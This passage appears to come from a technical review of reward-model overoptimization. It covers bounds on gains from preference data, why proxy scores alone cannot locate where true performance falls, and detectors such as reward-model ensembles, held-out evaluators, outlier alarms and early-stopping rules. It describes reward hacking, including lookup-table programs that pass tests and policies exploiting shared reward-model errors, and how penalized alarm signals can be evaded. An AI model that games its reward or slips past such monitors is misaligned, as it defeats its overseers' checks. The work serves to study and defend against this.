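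A correlation is much easier to estimate than an angle. Expert labels on a random sample of ordinary outputs are enough, although a small sample can miss rare outputs that affect the correlation. Without labels, the operator has to guess it. *Robust Optimization* treats the correlation, r, as a setting that balances caution against trust in the proxy.

The guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that the starting policy never shows, where the true reward could be arbitrarily low. This doesn't matter for best-of-n, which only chooses among the starting policy's outputs. But training can make extremely rare outputs common, and χ² then becomes so large that the guarantee is useless.

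### The data rule

Aouad and colleagues assume nothing about the size of the proxy's error. They ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, regardless of the method used to build a proxy from those comparisons.

The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The training data is a set of M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. The starting policy has no information about true values. A policy that has seen the comparisons picks a suitable response, and its KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K nats.

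The average improvement in true value is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Either the divergence or the data can be the limiting factor, and the proof treats them separately.

By an inequality from information theory, a divergence of K nats limits the gain to K/c + cσ²/2 for any positive number c. This limit is smallest at c = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Intuitively, concentrating on the best e⁻ᴷ fraction of responses produces a divergence of K nats, and for a normal distribution those responses start roughly σ√(2K) above the average.

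The amount of comparison data limits how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contains no information about other responses, so choosing one outside the data gains nothing on average. The policy can't do better than picking the best of the 2pM suitable responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average.

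Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then randomly draws about eᴷ of the ranked responses that suit the prompt and returns the best one. Its gain grows as σ√(2K) until K reaches about log(p√(2M)), when the draw includes every suitable response in the ranked set. Noisy comparisons give a similar result, because ranking the responses by their share of wins becomes accurate as the set grows.

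Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so this means increasing n, the number of candidates, in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theorem puts an upper bound on the gain but doesn't locate the point where true performance starts to fall. The bound is flat beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats. Suppose each response's proxy score is its expected true value given the comparisons, as in the proof by Aouad and colleagues. Any policy's average proxy score then equals its average true value, so optimizing harder never does harm. True performance can fall only if the proxy is worse than this, and the theorem doesn't cover how much worse real reward models are.

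The result is imprecise even as a guide to the plateau. The two halves of the proof give log(1 + 2pM) and log(p√(2M)), which differ by about a factor of two. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, these are 13.3 and 6.65 nats, which correspond to about 1.6 million and 2,100 candidates.

### What the experiment measured

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

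They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and calculated the average gold score of the best-of-n response for n up to 8,192. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all n. They repeated this with a method that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by giving high-scoring responses more weight instead of choosing one.

The peak gains closely followed a + b√(log M), with a and b fitted separately for each setting. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation across the ten values of M when the comparisons were noiseless, and 95–96% when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

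The square root has less support. For the smallest proxy with noiseless comparisons, a straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the square root, and with noisy comparisons the straight line fitted slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range. With noiseless comparisons, the square root fitted better for the two larger proxies. The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish, since gains proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

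The experiment tests the peak's height but not its location. The researchers found each peak from the gold scores, which an operator doesn't have, and then fitted a formula to its height. They didn't test whether the best n grows in proportion to M, which a stopping rule depends on.

The range of n was also too narrow for a full test of that prediction. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to 8.0 nats of divergence, while log M ran from 6.4 to 12.6. If p were 1, the limit from divergence would keep the ceiling on the gain from rising beyond about 1,500 comparisons. The measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. This is possible if p is well below 1 or if real proxies stay far below the ceiling, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

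In the theoretical model, a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it, but the experiment's evaluation prompts were all new, so the gains came from whatever the reward models had learned about good responses in general. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts, but don't provide a way to measure it. They also held the number of comparisons per prompt at 300, so their results apply to adding prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

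Suppose the best K is log M plus a constant. The constant depends on p and on the quality of the proxy, and an error of one nat in it changes the recommended number of candidates by a factor of about 2.7. An operator could determine the constant by using true labels to locate one turning point. If the best n were 50 with 10,000 comparisons, for example, the rule would give 500 with 100,000. The operator would then not have to find the turning point again after each round of data collection, but M alone isn't enough to find the first one.

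The constant could also differ between proxies, because two proxies trained on the same number of comparisons can have very different errors at the top of their rankings. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true objective's, the two become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. The number of comparisons contains no information about that tail. Wahi argues that a defensible stopping rule for prompt optimization needs a protected source of evidence about the quality of the work.

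## Can the turning point be found with no true labels at all?

The proxy's scores alone are not enough to find the turning point. Two tasks can produce the same scores at every level of optimization pressure while their true performance peaks at different points, so a rule that uses only the scores must stop at the wrong point on at least one of them. An operator without true labels needs either an assumption or another signal, such as disagreement among several reward models. The signals researchers have tried catch some real errors, but each can also miss a fall in true performance or lead an operator to stop a run that is still improving.

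### Two tasks with the same trace

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, prove this for robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those predicted to end nearest the goal, and samples new sequences around them. The true objective is for the robot to reach the goal, and the proxy is the predicted distance to it. Each round lowers the predicted distance, so the number of rounds is the optimization pressure. The *trace* is the list of predicted distances, one per round.

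Here is a case with invented numbers and a budget of 30 rounds:

| Planning stops at | Success on task A | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|
| rounds 1–9 | 40% | 40% |
| rounds 10–19 | 60% | 40% |
| rounds 20–30 | 40% | 60% |

Suppose that the two tasks have identical traces. The proof has three steps:

1. A rule that calculates the stopping round from the trace has the same input for both tasks, so it stops both at the same round.
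2. If that round is before 20, success on task B is 20 points below its best.
3. If that round is 20 or later, success on task A is 20 points below its best.

In general, if the fall on task A is x and the late rise on task B is y, the loss on one of the tasks is at least the smaller of x and y, even if the rule has the whole trace before it picks a round. Choosing at random can reduce this loss, but the average loss on one of the tasks is still at least xy/(x + y), which is 10 points here.

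The same argument applies to the coding example in the first section, which uses best-of-n. One program in 100 passed every test, and the test scores were the same whether that program was a worthless lookup table or the only one that always worked.

The proof assumes that the two traces are identical, and Zhang and colleagues don't show that this is true of any two of their real tasks. The proof also covers only the worst case, so a rule can still do well on average if the operator knows which kind of task is more common. If nine tasks in ten are like task B, always running all 30 rounds loses only 2 points on average, but the operator has to learn that proportion from something other than the trace.

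In their experiments on a navigation task called Wall, success peaked at 57.6% at round 11 and fell to 35.6% by round 30, while the predicted distance kept falling. A rule that stopped when the predicted distance stopped improving ran for 29 rounds on average and reached only 36.4% success. On PushT, where the robot pushes an object, success levelled off instead of falling, and the same rule cut about 12% of the rounds without lowering success. A flattening training loss is also a poor guide to when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) reports that a rule based on it caught 38.3% of the training runs with reward hacking and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

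The proof covers only rules that use the trace, so a rule that uses another signal could still work. But the same argument applies if the two tasks also match on that signal. To rely on a signal, we therefore need a reason to expect it to differ between tasks where true performance is falling and tasks where true performance is still rising.

### Disagreement among reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose. If one of them scores a response too high and the others don't, their scores differ, and an operator can measure the difference without labels.

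The assumption is that the models make different mistakes. Suppose the score from model i is

true value + shared error + own errorᵢ.

The true value and the shared error are the same for every model, so the spread of the scores depends only on the models' own errors. Disagreement between models therefore can't be used to detect a mistake they all make. It can also grow while true performance is improving. For example, if the errors are independent and normally distributed, best-of-n never gets worse as n increases, but the model used for selection increasingly overrates the winner relative to the other models.

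Early experiments used disagreement to improve the proxy, not to decide when to stop. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger gold model as the true objective. In some experiments they made a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They combined the five scores in three ways:

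- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

Best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500 when it used the lowest score or the variance penalty. The plain mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on KL divergence. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large and noticeably lowered performance.

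At about the same time, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) found less encouraging results with human preference data. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, as the assumption predicts. Ensembles with varied pretraining also produced better policies than ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning.

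Some errors, however, were common to all five members of an ensemble:

- **Assistant replies.** About half of the trained policy's replies were lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- **Summaries trained on preferences.** Their length doubled, and they copied more from the original text.
- **Summaries trained for factual accuracy.** They became shorter and left out numbers.

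Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but not for responses far from it. Optimization can move the policy to unfamiliar responses that all the models in the ensemble overrate in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested disagreement directly as a stopping signal in 2026. Their planner made several predictions for each action sequence, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and measured how far apart the predictions were. They added a guard to the rule that stops when the predicted distance stalls. The guard stopped planning once disagreement exceeded a chosen multiple of its lowest level so far. On Cube, an object-manipulation task, success had peaked early:

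| Stopping rule on Cube | Success | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 rounds | 71.3% | 10 |
| Always 30 rounds | 61.0% | 30 |
| Stalled distance only | 67.0% | 28.3 |
| Guard at 1.15 times the lowest level | 68.7% | 18.1 |
| Guard at 1.3 times | 64.0% | 20.5 |
| Guard at 1.5 times | 66.7% | 22.3 |

None of the guards matched the success rate of running a fixed 10 rounds. Each figure comes from 150 attempts and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences among the guards could easily be due to chance. The damage was much clearer on PushT, where the guard at 1.3 stopped after 12 rounds on average with 69.3% success, compared with 92–98% without it.

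Four other detectors did no better at separating Cube from the tasks where success levelled off. One of them compared the predicted outcome with the actual outcome after the robot moved. These tests don't settle how well separately trained reward models would do, because all the predictions came from one network. Eisenstein and colleagues had suggested that this kind of uncertainty estimate might share the weakness of ensembles far from the training data.

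### A reward model kept out of training

An operator can train a second reward model on different preference data, optimize the policy against the first, and stop when the second model's average score peaks. This requires extra preference data, but no one has to judge the optimized outputs.

In the coding example from the first section, suppose that a second reward model reads each program and rates it out of 20. It gives poor programs 10, honest attempts 19 and lookup tables 0. The average rating of the returned program is then

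10 × 0.60ⁿ + 19 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.60ⁿ).

The second model's average rating peaks at n = 6, where the chance of a working program is less than one percentage point below its maximum, which is at n = 8. That model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it doesn't overrate the same programs as the tests do. If it also rated lookup tables 20, its average rating would equal the average number of tests passed and would never fall.

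Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split the preference data between two reward models and optimized a policy against one of them. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Such a gap shows that the policy is exploiting errors that only the model it was optimized against makes, but true performance may still be rising.

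Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the gap probably understated the problem, because both reward models came from language models pretrained on the same data. In their own experiments, reward models with the same pretraining as the one that chose the winners rated them too highly, while models with different pretraining rated them significantly lower.

An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the proxy can also miss declines in quality. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and again with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. PaLM 2's ratings fell in more cases as the policy moved further from its starting point. If those ratings were right, an operator who relied on the larger reward model would have stopped too late in the additional cases.

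An operator could use a gold model as a separate evaluator, so the 2026 gold-model experiments also show which failures such an evaluator can detect. In the medical rubric experiment, the stronger judge detected a fall that the training judge missed. But the two gold reward models that Wang and colleagues used missed the collapse in correct factual answers. Using a different model or averaging two isn't enough if the evaluators reward the same fault as the proxy.

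### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model converts a response into a list of numbers, called the *internal representation*, before it calculates a score. If responses that exploit the model's errors have unusual representations, an operator could detect them even while their scores look normal.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model built for this purpose. InfoRM is trained to form a representation of the text that predicts which response people prefer, with a penalty for keeping other information. The penalty is meant to discard features such as length that happen to accompany preferred responses.

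They then measure how unusual a response is compared with responses from the starting policy. Let μ be the average representation of those ordinary responses, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a representation s is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

D² gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses vary little. If ordinary representations are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, so one can set a threshold that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The alarm is the share of the current policy's responses whose D² exceeds that threshold. Miao and colleagues propose using this share to choose training settings and stop training early.

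The researchers tested the link to reward hacking with four language models and fifteen sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they showed common signs of hacking, such as excessive caution or repetition. Hacked responses were consistently much further from the ordinary ones than other responses from the same trained policy were. They did not see this separation in standard reward models, so an operator can't simply add the alarm to an existing proxy.

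The test shows that outliers tend to match faults that GPT-4 can recognize. Locating a turning point is harder, because average performance can rise while some responses are being hacked. Suppose hacked responses are worth 0 and their share grows from 0 to 15%, while the average value of the rest rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The overall average then rises from 0.60 to 0.68. The alarm measures the share of unusual responses but not how much the others have improved, so an operator would need true labels to decide what share is too large.

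Outliers can also be improvements. In the coding example, suppose the representation places each of the three types of program at its own point in a plane. A type that makes up a share p of the starting policy's programs then has D² = 1/p − 1. The 1% threshold in two dimensions is 9.2, so the alarm flags only the rare type, whose D² is 99. It flags 8% of the returned programs at n = 8 and 63% at n = 100. It would flag the same percentages whether the rare program was a worthless lookup table or the only one that always works.

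The alarm can miss a fall in true value when harmful responses are already common in the starting policy. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, polished guesses made up a third of the starting policy's answers, so their D² would be only 2. Training could replace every checked answer with a polished guess, lowering the true value from 0.67 to 0.40, without producing any outliers.

### The shape of the score distribution

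The scores of many candidates for one request contain more information than the highest score alone. If the scores of correct and wrong answers form two separate humps, an operator might be able to use them to estimate when wrong answers will start to get the highest score.

Yano and colleagues turn this idea into a stopping rule for best-of-n. Once there are at least 32 candidates, the rule works as follows:

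1. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
2. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the supposed wrong answers have the wider spread, put the two means and spreads into the crossover formula from the section on best-of-n.
4. Stop if the formula's answer is no larger than the number of candidates already drawn, and return the one with the highest score.

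The decision to stop depends on the second step. Suppose that half of the scores come from a narrow hump with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and half from a wide hump with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the narrow hump contains the correct answers, success peaks at 73% with five candidates and then falls as more are added. If the wide hump contains them, success is 27% with five candidates and then rises towards 100%. The unlabelled scores are the same in both cases, so the operator can decide whether to stop only by assuming which hump contains the correct answers.

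Yano and colleagues used true labels to check how often the assumption holds. It fails in 11.1% of problems, which divide into two groups:

- In 1.4% of problems, correct answers had the lower mean and the wider spread. Success would eventually recover, but the rule may stop before it does.
- In 9.7%, correct answers had the lower mean and no wider spread than wrong ones. The rule never stops these problems early, although extra candidates make the result steadily worse.

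As a safeguard, the paper suggests stopping only if the two means are at least one point apart on the reward model's scale. With that gap required, the pattern the rule is designed for occurs in 57.19% of problems, and the pattern in which it may miss a recovery occurs in 0.40%. The paper describes the 57.19% as a share of the possible hacking cases, but its table gives both figures as shares of all problems. Without the required gap, the intended pattern occurs in 70.76% of problems, so the safeguard keeps about 81% of those cases.

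The researchers used true labels to separate the groups behind both percentages, so the percentages don't show how often a mixture fitted to unlabelled scores finds the same groups. They also include problems where the predicted fall would come at an impractically large n. The normal distribution was often a poor fit too. In a check on one set of mathematics answers, scores from the smallest Skywork reward model passed a normality test on 45% of problems for correct answers and 23% for wrong ones.

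Yano and colleagues tested the complete rule without giving it any labels. Across all problems, for the four reward models in the table below, it saved 21–32% of the cost at a budget of 8,192 candidates. Success changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for three of them and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth. The table covers only the problems with reward hacking:

| Reward model | Highest average success without the rule | Success at 8,192 without the rule | Success at 8,192 with the rule |
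|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 16.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork 4B | 26.1% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule recovered between 26% and 44% of the drop from the highest average, so it reduced the harm but usually did not stop near the turning point. One reason is that the crossover formula tends to give a larger n than the one that maximizes success. The minimum of 32 candidates also limits the rule. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, the two clearest falls with real reward models began after n = 2 and n = 4, so this rule would have stopped too late even with a perfect estimate.

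*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), uses only the highest scores. As Gui and colleagues describe it, the method uses the heaviness of the upper tail to choose how strongly to favour high-scoring candidates. It measures heaviness with the Hill estimator, which averages log(score/cutoff) over all scores above a cutoff. A larger average means a heavier tail. When the tail is heavy, the method favours high-scoring candidates less strongly, on the assumption that extreme scores are then more likely to be errors.

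A heavy tail can also come from correct answers. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a correct answer scores above s with probability 1/s², while a wrong one does with probability 1/s³. Of the answers that score above 10, 91% are correct. If the two distributions are swapped, only 9% are correct, but the overall distribution of scores stays the same, and so does the Hill estimate. Yano and colleagues also point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers have the heavier tail.

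Gui and colleagues did not compare their method with *Best-of-Tails*, because their public data lacked information that *Best-of-Tails* requires. They found that a simpler measure, the spread of the highest scores, did worse than guessing at predicting where a cap on n would help (an AUC of 0.355, compared with 0.5 for guessing). To identify the type of tail, they plot the scores of wrong answers separately, which requires labels.

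### When a signal becomes part of the target

If a signal warns of errors, it is natural to penalize it during training. The policy is then optimized against

proxy − λ × signal,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a new proxy, and two tasks can have the same trace under it and still have different turning points.

Coste and colleagues found that, with a quarter of the labels wrong, disagreement among their reward models, measured as variance, grew about 2.5 times during reinforcement learning when the policy was optimized for the mean score. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The penalized policy also had a higher gold score, so at least part of the smaller increase reflected a real improvement.

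But the low variance was partly a direct result of the penalty. A policy trained with the penalty avoids responses on which the reward models disagree, and can still exploit errors they share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A threshold chosen from unpenalized runs may therefore never trigger, even if the shared errors are doing serious harm.

Miao and colleagues similarly subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. When GPT-4 judged responses to prompts that test harmlessness, Llama 2 7B trained with this penalty beat the same model trained without it in 39% of comparisons, lost in 16%, and tied in the rest. The penalty seems to help, but it also directly reduces the number of outliers, so a low outlier count becomes weaker evidence that the policy has avoided reward hacking.

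The penalty can also hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues made their planner avoid action sequences with uncertain predictions, success rose by up to 3.3 points on a reaching task but fell by as much as 13.4 points on a navigation task. Some tasks require the robot to act where its predictions are uncertain, even though those predictions may be wrong.

Keeping an alarm signal out of the reward does not fully protect it, because an operator can also optimize against it by choosing among runs. Someone who trains twenty policies with different settings and keeps the one with the fewest outliers is doing best-of-20 with the alarm as part of the proxy. That policy's lower count will be partly luck, and may also be partly due to faults the alarm can't detect. The selected policy therefore needs a check that wasn't used to choose it, preferably one that can detect faults the alarm misses.

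## How many true labels does it take to find the turning point?

A few dozen true labels can reveal a large fall in true performance, but locating the peak exactly can take tens of thousands. The number depends mainly on the smallest difference the operator needs to detect.

Suppose each label records whether one output is correct. If the true share of correct outputs is p, the share found in m labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), as Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). To compare two settings, such as two values of n or two checkpoints of a training run, an operator needs about

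m = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels for each setting. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Telling 60% correct from 55% correct therefore takes about 1,500 labels per setting. Halving the difference roughly quadruples that number.

In the coding example from the first section, the chance of a working program peaks at 72.5% with n = 8. The table shows how many labels per setting it takes to tell a larger n from n = 8.

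| Candidates compared (n) | Chance that the program works | Labels per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.9% | 85,000 |
| 16 | 68.1% | 1,700 |
| 30 | 59.2% | 200 |
| 100 | 29.3% | 17 |

The distinctions that take the most labels to detect matter least. Choosing n = 10 instead of n = 8 loses only 0.6 percentage points, so few operators would collect 85,000 labels to avoid that loss.

### Choosing n from a labelled sample

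HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n once, before use, from a sample of outputs that have both proxy scores and true scores. It relies on the earlier formula that expresses V(n), the expected true value of the best-of-n pick, through Q(u), the average true value at percentile u of the proxy's ranking. The slope of V is

V′(n) = ∫ Q(u) · uⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + n·log u) du.

The factor 1 + n·log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n moves weight from outputs below that percentile to outputs above it. The percentile is near the 90th at n = 10 and near the 99th at n = 100. At the turning point, this shift doesn't change true value, so the slope is zero.

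HedgeTune looks for that point in four steps:

1. Replace each proxy score in the sample with its percentile u.
2. For a trial value of n, multiply each true score by uⁿ⁻¹(1 + n·log u).
3. Add up the results to estimate the slope.
4. Adjust n until the sum is zero, then round to a whole number.

For the earlier example Q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, the slope is zero when 1/(n + 1)² = 100/(n + 100)². This gives n = 10, the peak in the earlier table.

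Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They used a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy was identical to it, except among the top-scoring 5% to 20% of summaries, where they reversed the order. The true reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak.

The next experiment used small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune again found the peak in runs where the gold score rose and then fell. When the gold score fell from the start, the best choice was n = 1.

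In a few runs, the gold score stayed flat or fell at first and rose only at large n. A zero slope in those runs marks the lowest point of the curve, so a program that looks only for a zero slope could return the worst n. An operator should check that the slope changes from positive to negative, and compare the result with the smallest and largest n available.

These experiments used more than ten million gold scores, so they show that the calculation works when labels are plentiful. They don't show how few are enough. A random sample is an inefficient way to learn about a large n, because most random outputs would never win. If true scores vary about equally at every percentile, M random labels estimate V(n) about as precisely as

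M × (2n − 1)/n²

labels on actual winners. At n = 100, for example, 10,000 random labels are worth about 200 labels on winners, and matching 1,500 labels on winners would take about 75,000.

One advantage of labeling randomly chosen outputs is that the same sample can be used for every n and for any other proxy. A compromise is to label more outputs near the top of the ranking and give each of them less weight in the calculation.

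### Auditing the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues propose a simpler check for operators who already have a pool of labelled outputs. They calculate the *tail excess*, the average true value of the top-scoring outputs minus the average true value of all outputs. If it is negative, the outputs that the proxy scores highest are worse than average.

They tested this on the five public benchmarks from the section on best-of-n, each with about 510 prompts and roughly 16,000 labelled answers. The top-scoring group was the best four of the 32 answers to each prompt. The procedure was:

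1. Divide the prompts into two halves.
2. Calculate the tail excess on one half. If it isn't negative, keep n = 32.
3. If it is negative, choose the cap on n, from eight values between 1 and 32, that gives the highest success rate on that half.
4. Measure on the other half how much the cap improves on n = 32.
5. Swap the halves and repeat.

As with locating a peak, the split keeps a lucky choice from inflating the estimated benefit.

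Of the 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark, only the six programming cases described earlier had a negative tail excess. Capping n raised the success rate in those six cases by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The average gain across all 65 was 0.85 points, because most kept n = 32.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether the tail excess could predict where a cap would help. They split each of the 65 combinations in half, and for nine of the 130 halves, the cap chosen on that half clearly improved results on the other. They measured predictive accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the cap helped ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen case where it didn't.

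| Predictor | Needs true labels? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | yes | 0.983 |
| Rank accuracy | yes | 0.972 |
| Spread of the highest scores | no | 0.355 |

Rank accuracy is the probability that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. It did well enough here that its disadvantage could be due to chance. It probably did well because the six bad cases were bad throughout, with rank accuracies between 39% and 54%. An ordinary accuracy test on code would have given an operator reason to avoid all six reward models. The tail excess should be more useful when a proxy is accurate overall and fails only among the highest-scoring answers, but these data contain no clear case of that.

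The result also depends on how many answers the top-scoring group includes. Eurus-RM-7B was the only model with a clear rise and fall, and its tail excess changed from −0.014 with the top four answers to +0.003 with the top eight.

In the coding example, measuring too wide a top group hides the decline. The top eighth of programs are mostly honest attempts, so 74% of them work, compared with 31% of all programs. The tail excess is strongly positive, and the procedure would keep n = 32, even though the chance of a working program is only 58% there, compared with 72.5% at n = 8. The tail excess turns negative only when the group is narrow enough for the lookup tables in the top 1% to dominate it. Even then, its sign shows only whether the top group is worse than average, so the operator has to estimate the whole curve to find a peak at a smaller n.

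### Why a pool can't certify a larger n

As described earlier, a defect in the top share d of outputs has little effect until n nears 1/d. If the defect is in the top 1 in 10,000 outputs, then at n = 32 about one winner in 310 has it. About 510 labelled winners would include one or two with the defect, and the operator couldn't tell them from ordinary failures.

Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out such a defect. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1 and the pool has K outputs per prompt. For any tolerance γ, changing only the top γ/K share of the policy's possible outputs so that they are worth no more than average changes V(n) by at most γ for every n up to K. But as n grows beyond K, V(n) eventually returns to the value of a random draw.

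With K = 32 and γ = 0.001, the change affects one output in 32,000. Detecting the change at n = 32, where it would hardly matter, could take about four million labels per setting. A good result at n = 32 therefore supports using n = 32, but not n = 1,000.

Testing a larger n takes more candidates but not necessarily more labels. An operator can generate 1,000 candidates for each prompt and label only the candidate with the highest proxy score. With 1,500 prompts, this takes 1.5 million candidates and 1,500 labels.

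### Stopping a run in progress

Early stopping is an old technique in machine learning. A developer sets aside examples with known answers, measures the model's error on them at intervals during training, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest error. *EvalStop* cites a 1998 chapter by Lutz Prechelt, *Early Stopping – But When?*, as the classic source.

The method takes little labeling when the developer can reuse the same answers at every checkpoint, as with multiple-choice questions or hidden tests for code. It takes much more when experts have to judge free-form outputs, because each checkpoint produces new outputs to judge. The held-out data must also measure the true objective, because the model's error on the proxy can keep falling while its true performance gets worse.

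*EvalStop* applies early stopping to cloud platforms that run many customers' training jobs. By default, the platform evaluates each job after every 15% of training. If the evaluation score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another job.

The tests used only simulated training runs. In the main experiment, 80% of the jobs trained a model against a reward model. About 60% of these overoptimized, with the evaluation score peaking between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then falling by 0.10 to 0.30. The rest improved until the end, apart from noise. The table compares three stopping rules.

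| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing jobs caught | Stopped jobs that were overoptimizing | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point, at 50% or 65% of training | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |

*EvalStop* describes the last column as the share of healthy reward-model jobs that each rule stopped. But the fixed rule stops all such jobs, so its figure should be 100%. The published 64.5% fits only if the count also includes healthy jobs from other types of training, which the rule never stops. If so, the two-fall rule still stopped only about 2.4% of the healthy reward-model jobs.

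The larger problem is that the researchers built the rise and fall into the simulated curves. The simulation shows that the rule can recognize this shape through moderate noise, but not that real runs have it. *EvalStop* names replaying the rule on real training records as the main missing test. Miao and colleagues improved real training runs by stopping early, but they used their label-free count of outliers instead of an evaluation score.

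The simulator also shows how the rule depends on the amount of evaluation data. The second column of the next table converts each noise level into a number of labels, assuming the score is the share of correct answers and is near 50%.

| Standard error of each evaluation | Labels per evaluation | Overoptimizing jobs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 98% | 2.9% |
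| 0.05 | 100 | 89% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 40 | 77% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 70% | 14.0% |

A hundred labels per evaluation work fairly well here because the simulated falls are large and the healthy jobs keep improving. The fall in the medical rubric experiment described earlier was only about 3 points, spread over many checkpoints, so the same number of labels would probably miss it.

Flat or slowly rising curves would also cause more false alarms. If true performance is constant and the errors are independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice. The chance of seeing two falls in a row at least once is 77% over 10 evaluations and 97% over 20. Stopping on a true plateau does no harm, but the rule would stop almost as readily if true performance were rising slowly compared with the noise.

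The number of falls to wait for has to suit the evaluation schedule. Raising the required number from two to four reduced the number of jobs *EvalStop* stopped from 93 to two, because training usually ended fewer than four evaluations after the peak. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval and less than 1% at an interval of 30%.

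### Labels per checkpoint

At 1,500 labels each, comparing 20 checkpoints would take 30,000 labels. If the curve has a single peak and the operator has saved every checkpoint, labelling six of them, with 9,000 labels in total, can be enough to find the best. The operator starts by comparing checkpoints 8 and 13. If 13 is worse, the peak must come before 13, and if 8 is worse, the peak must come after 8. The operator then repeats the comparison on the remaining checkpoints. The run has to continue past the peak for this to work, and a temporary dip could lead the operator to discard the checkpoints that contain the peak. Near the peak, 1,500 labels per checkpoint may not be enough to tell which is better, but choosing the wrong one there does little harm.

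Comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt, as described earlier, further reduces the number of labels needed. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkpoints' results halves the number needed to tell 60% from 55%, to about 765 per checkpoint. Checkpoints from the same run may be even more strongly correlated.

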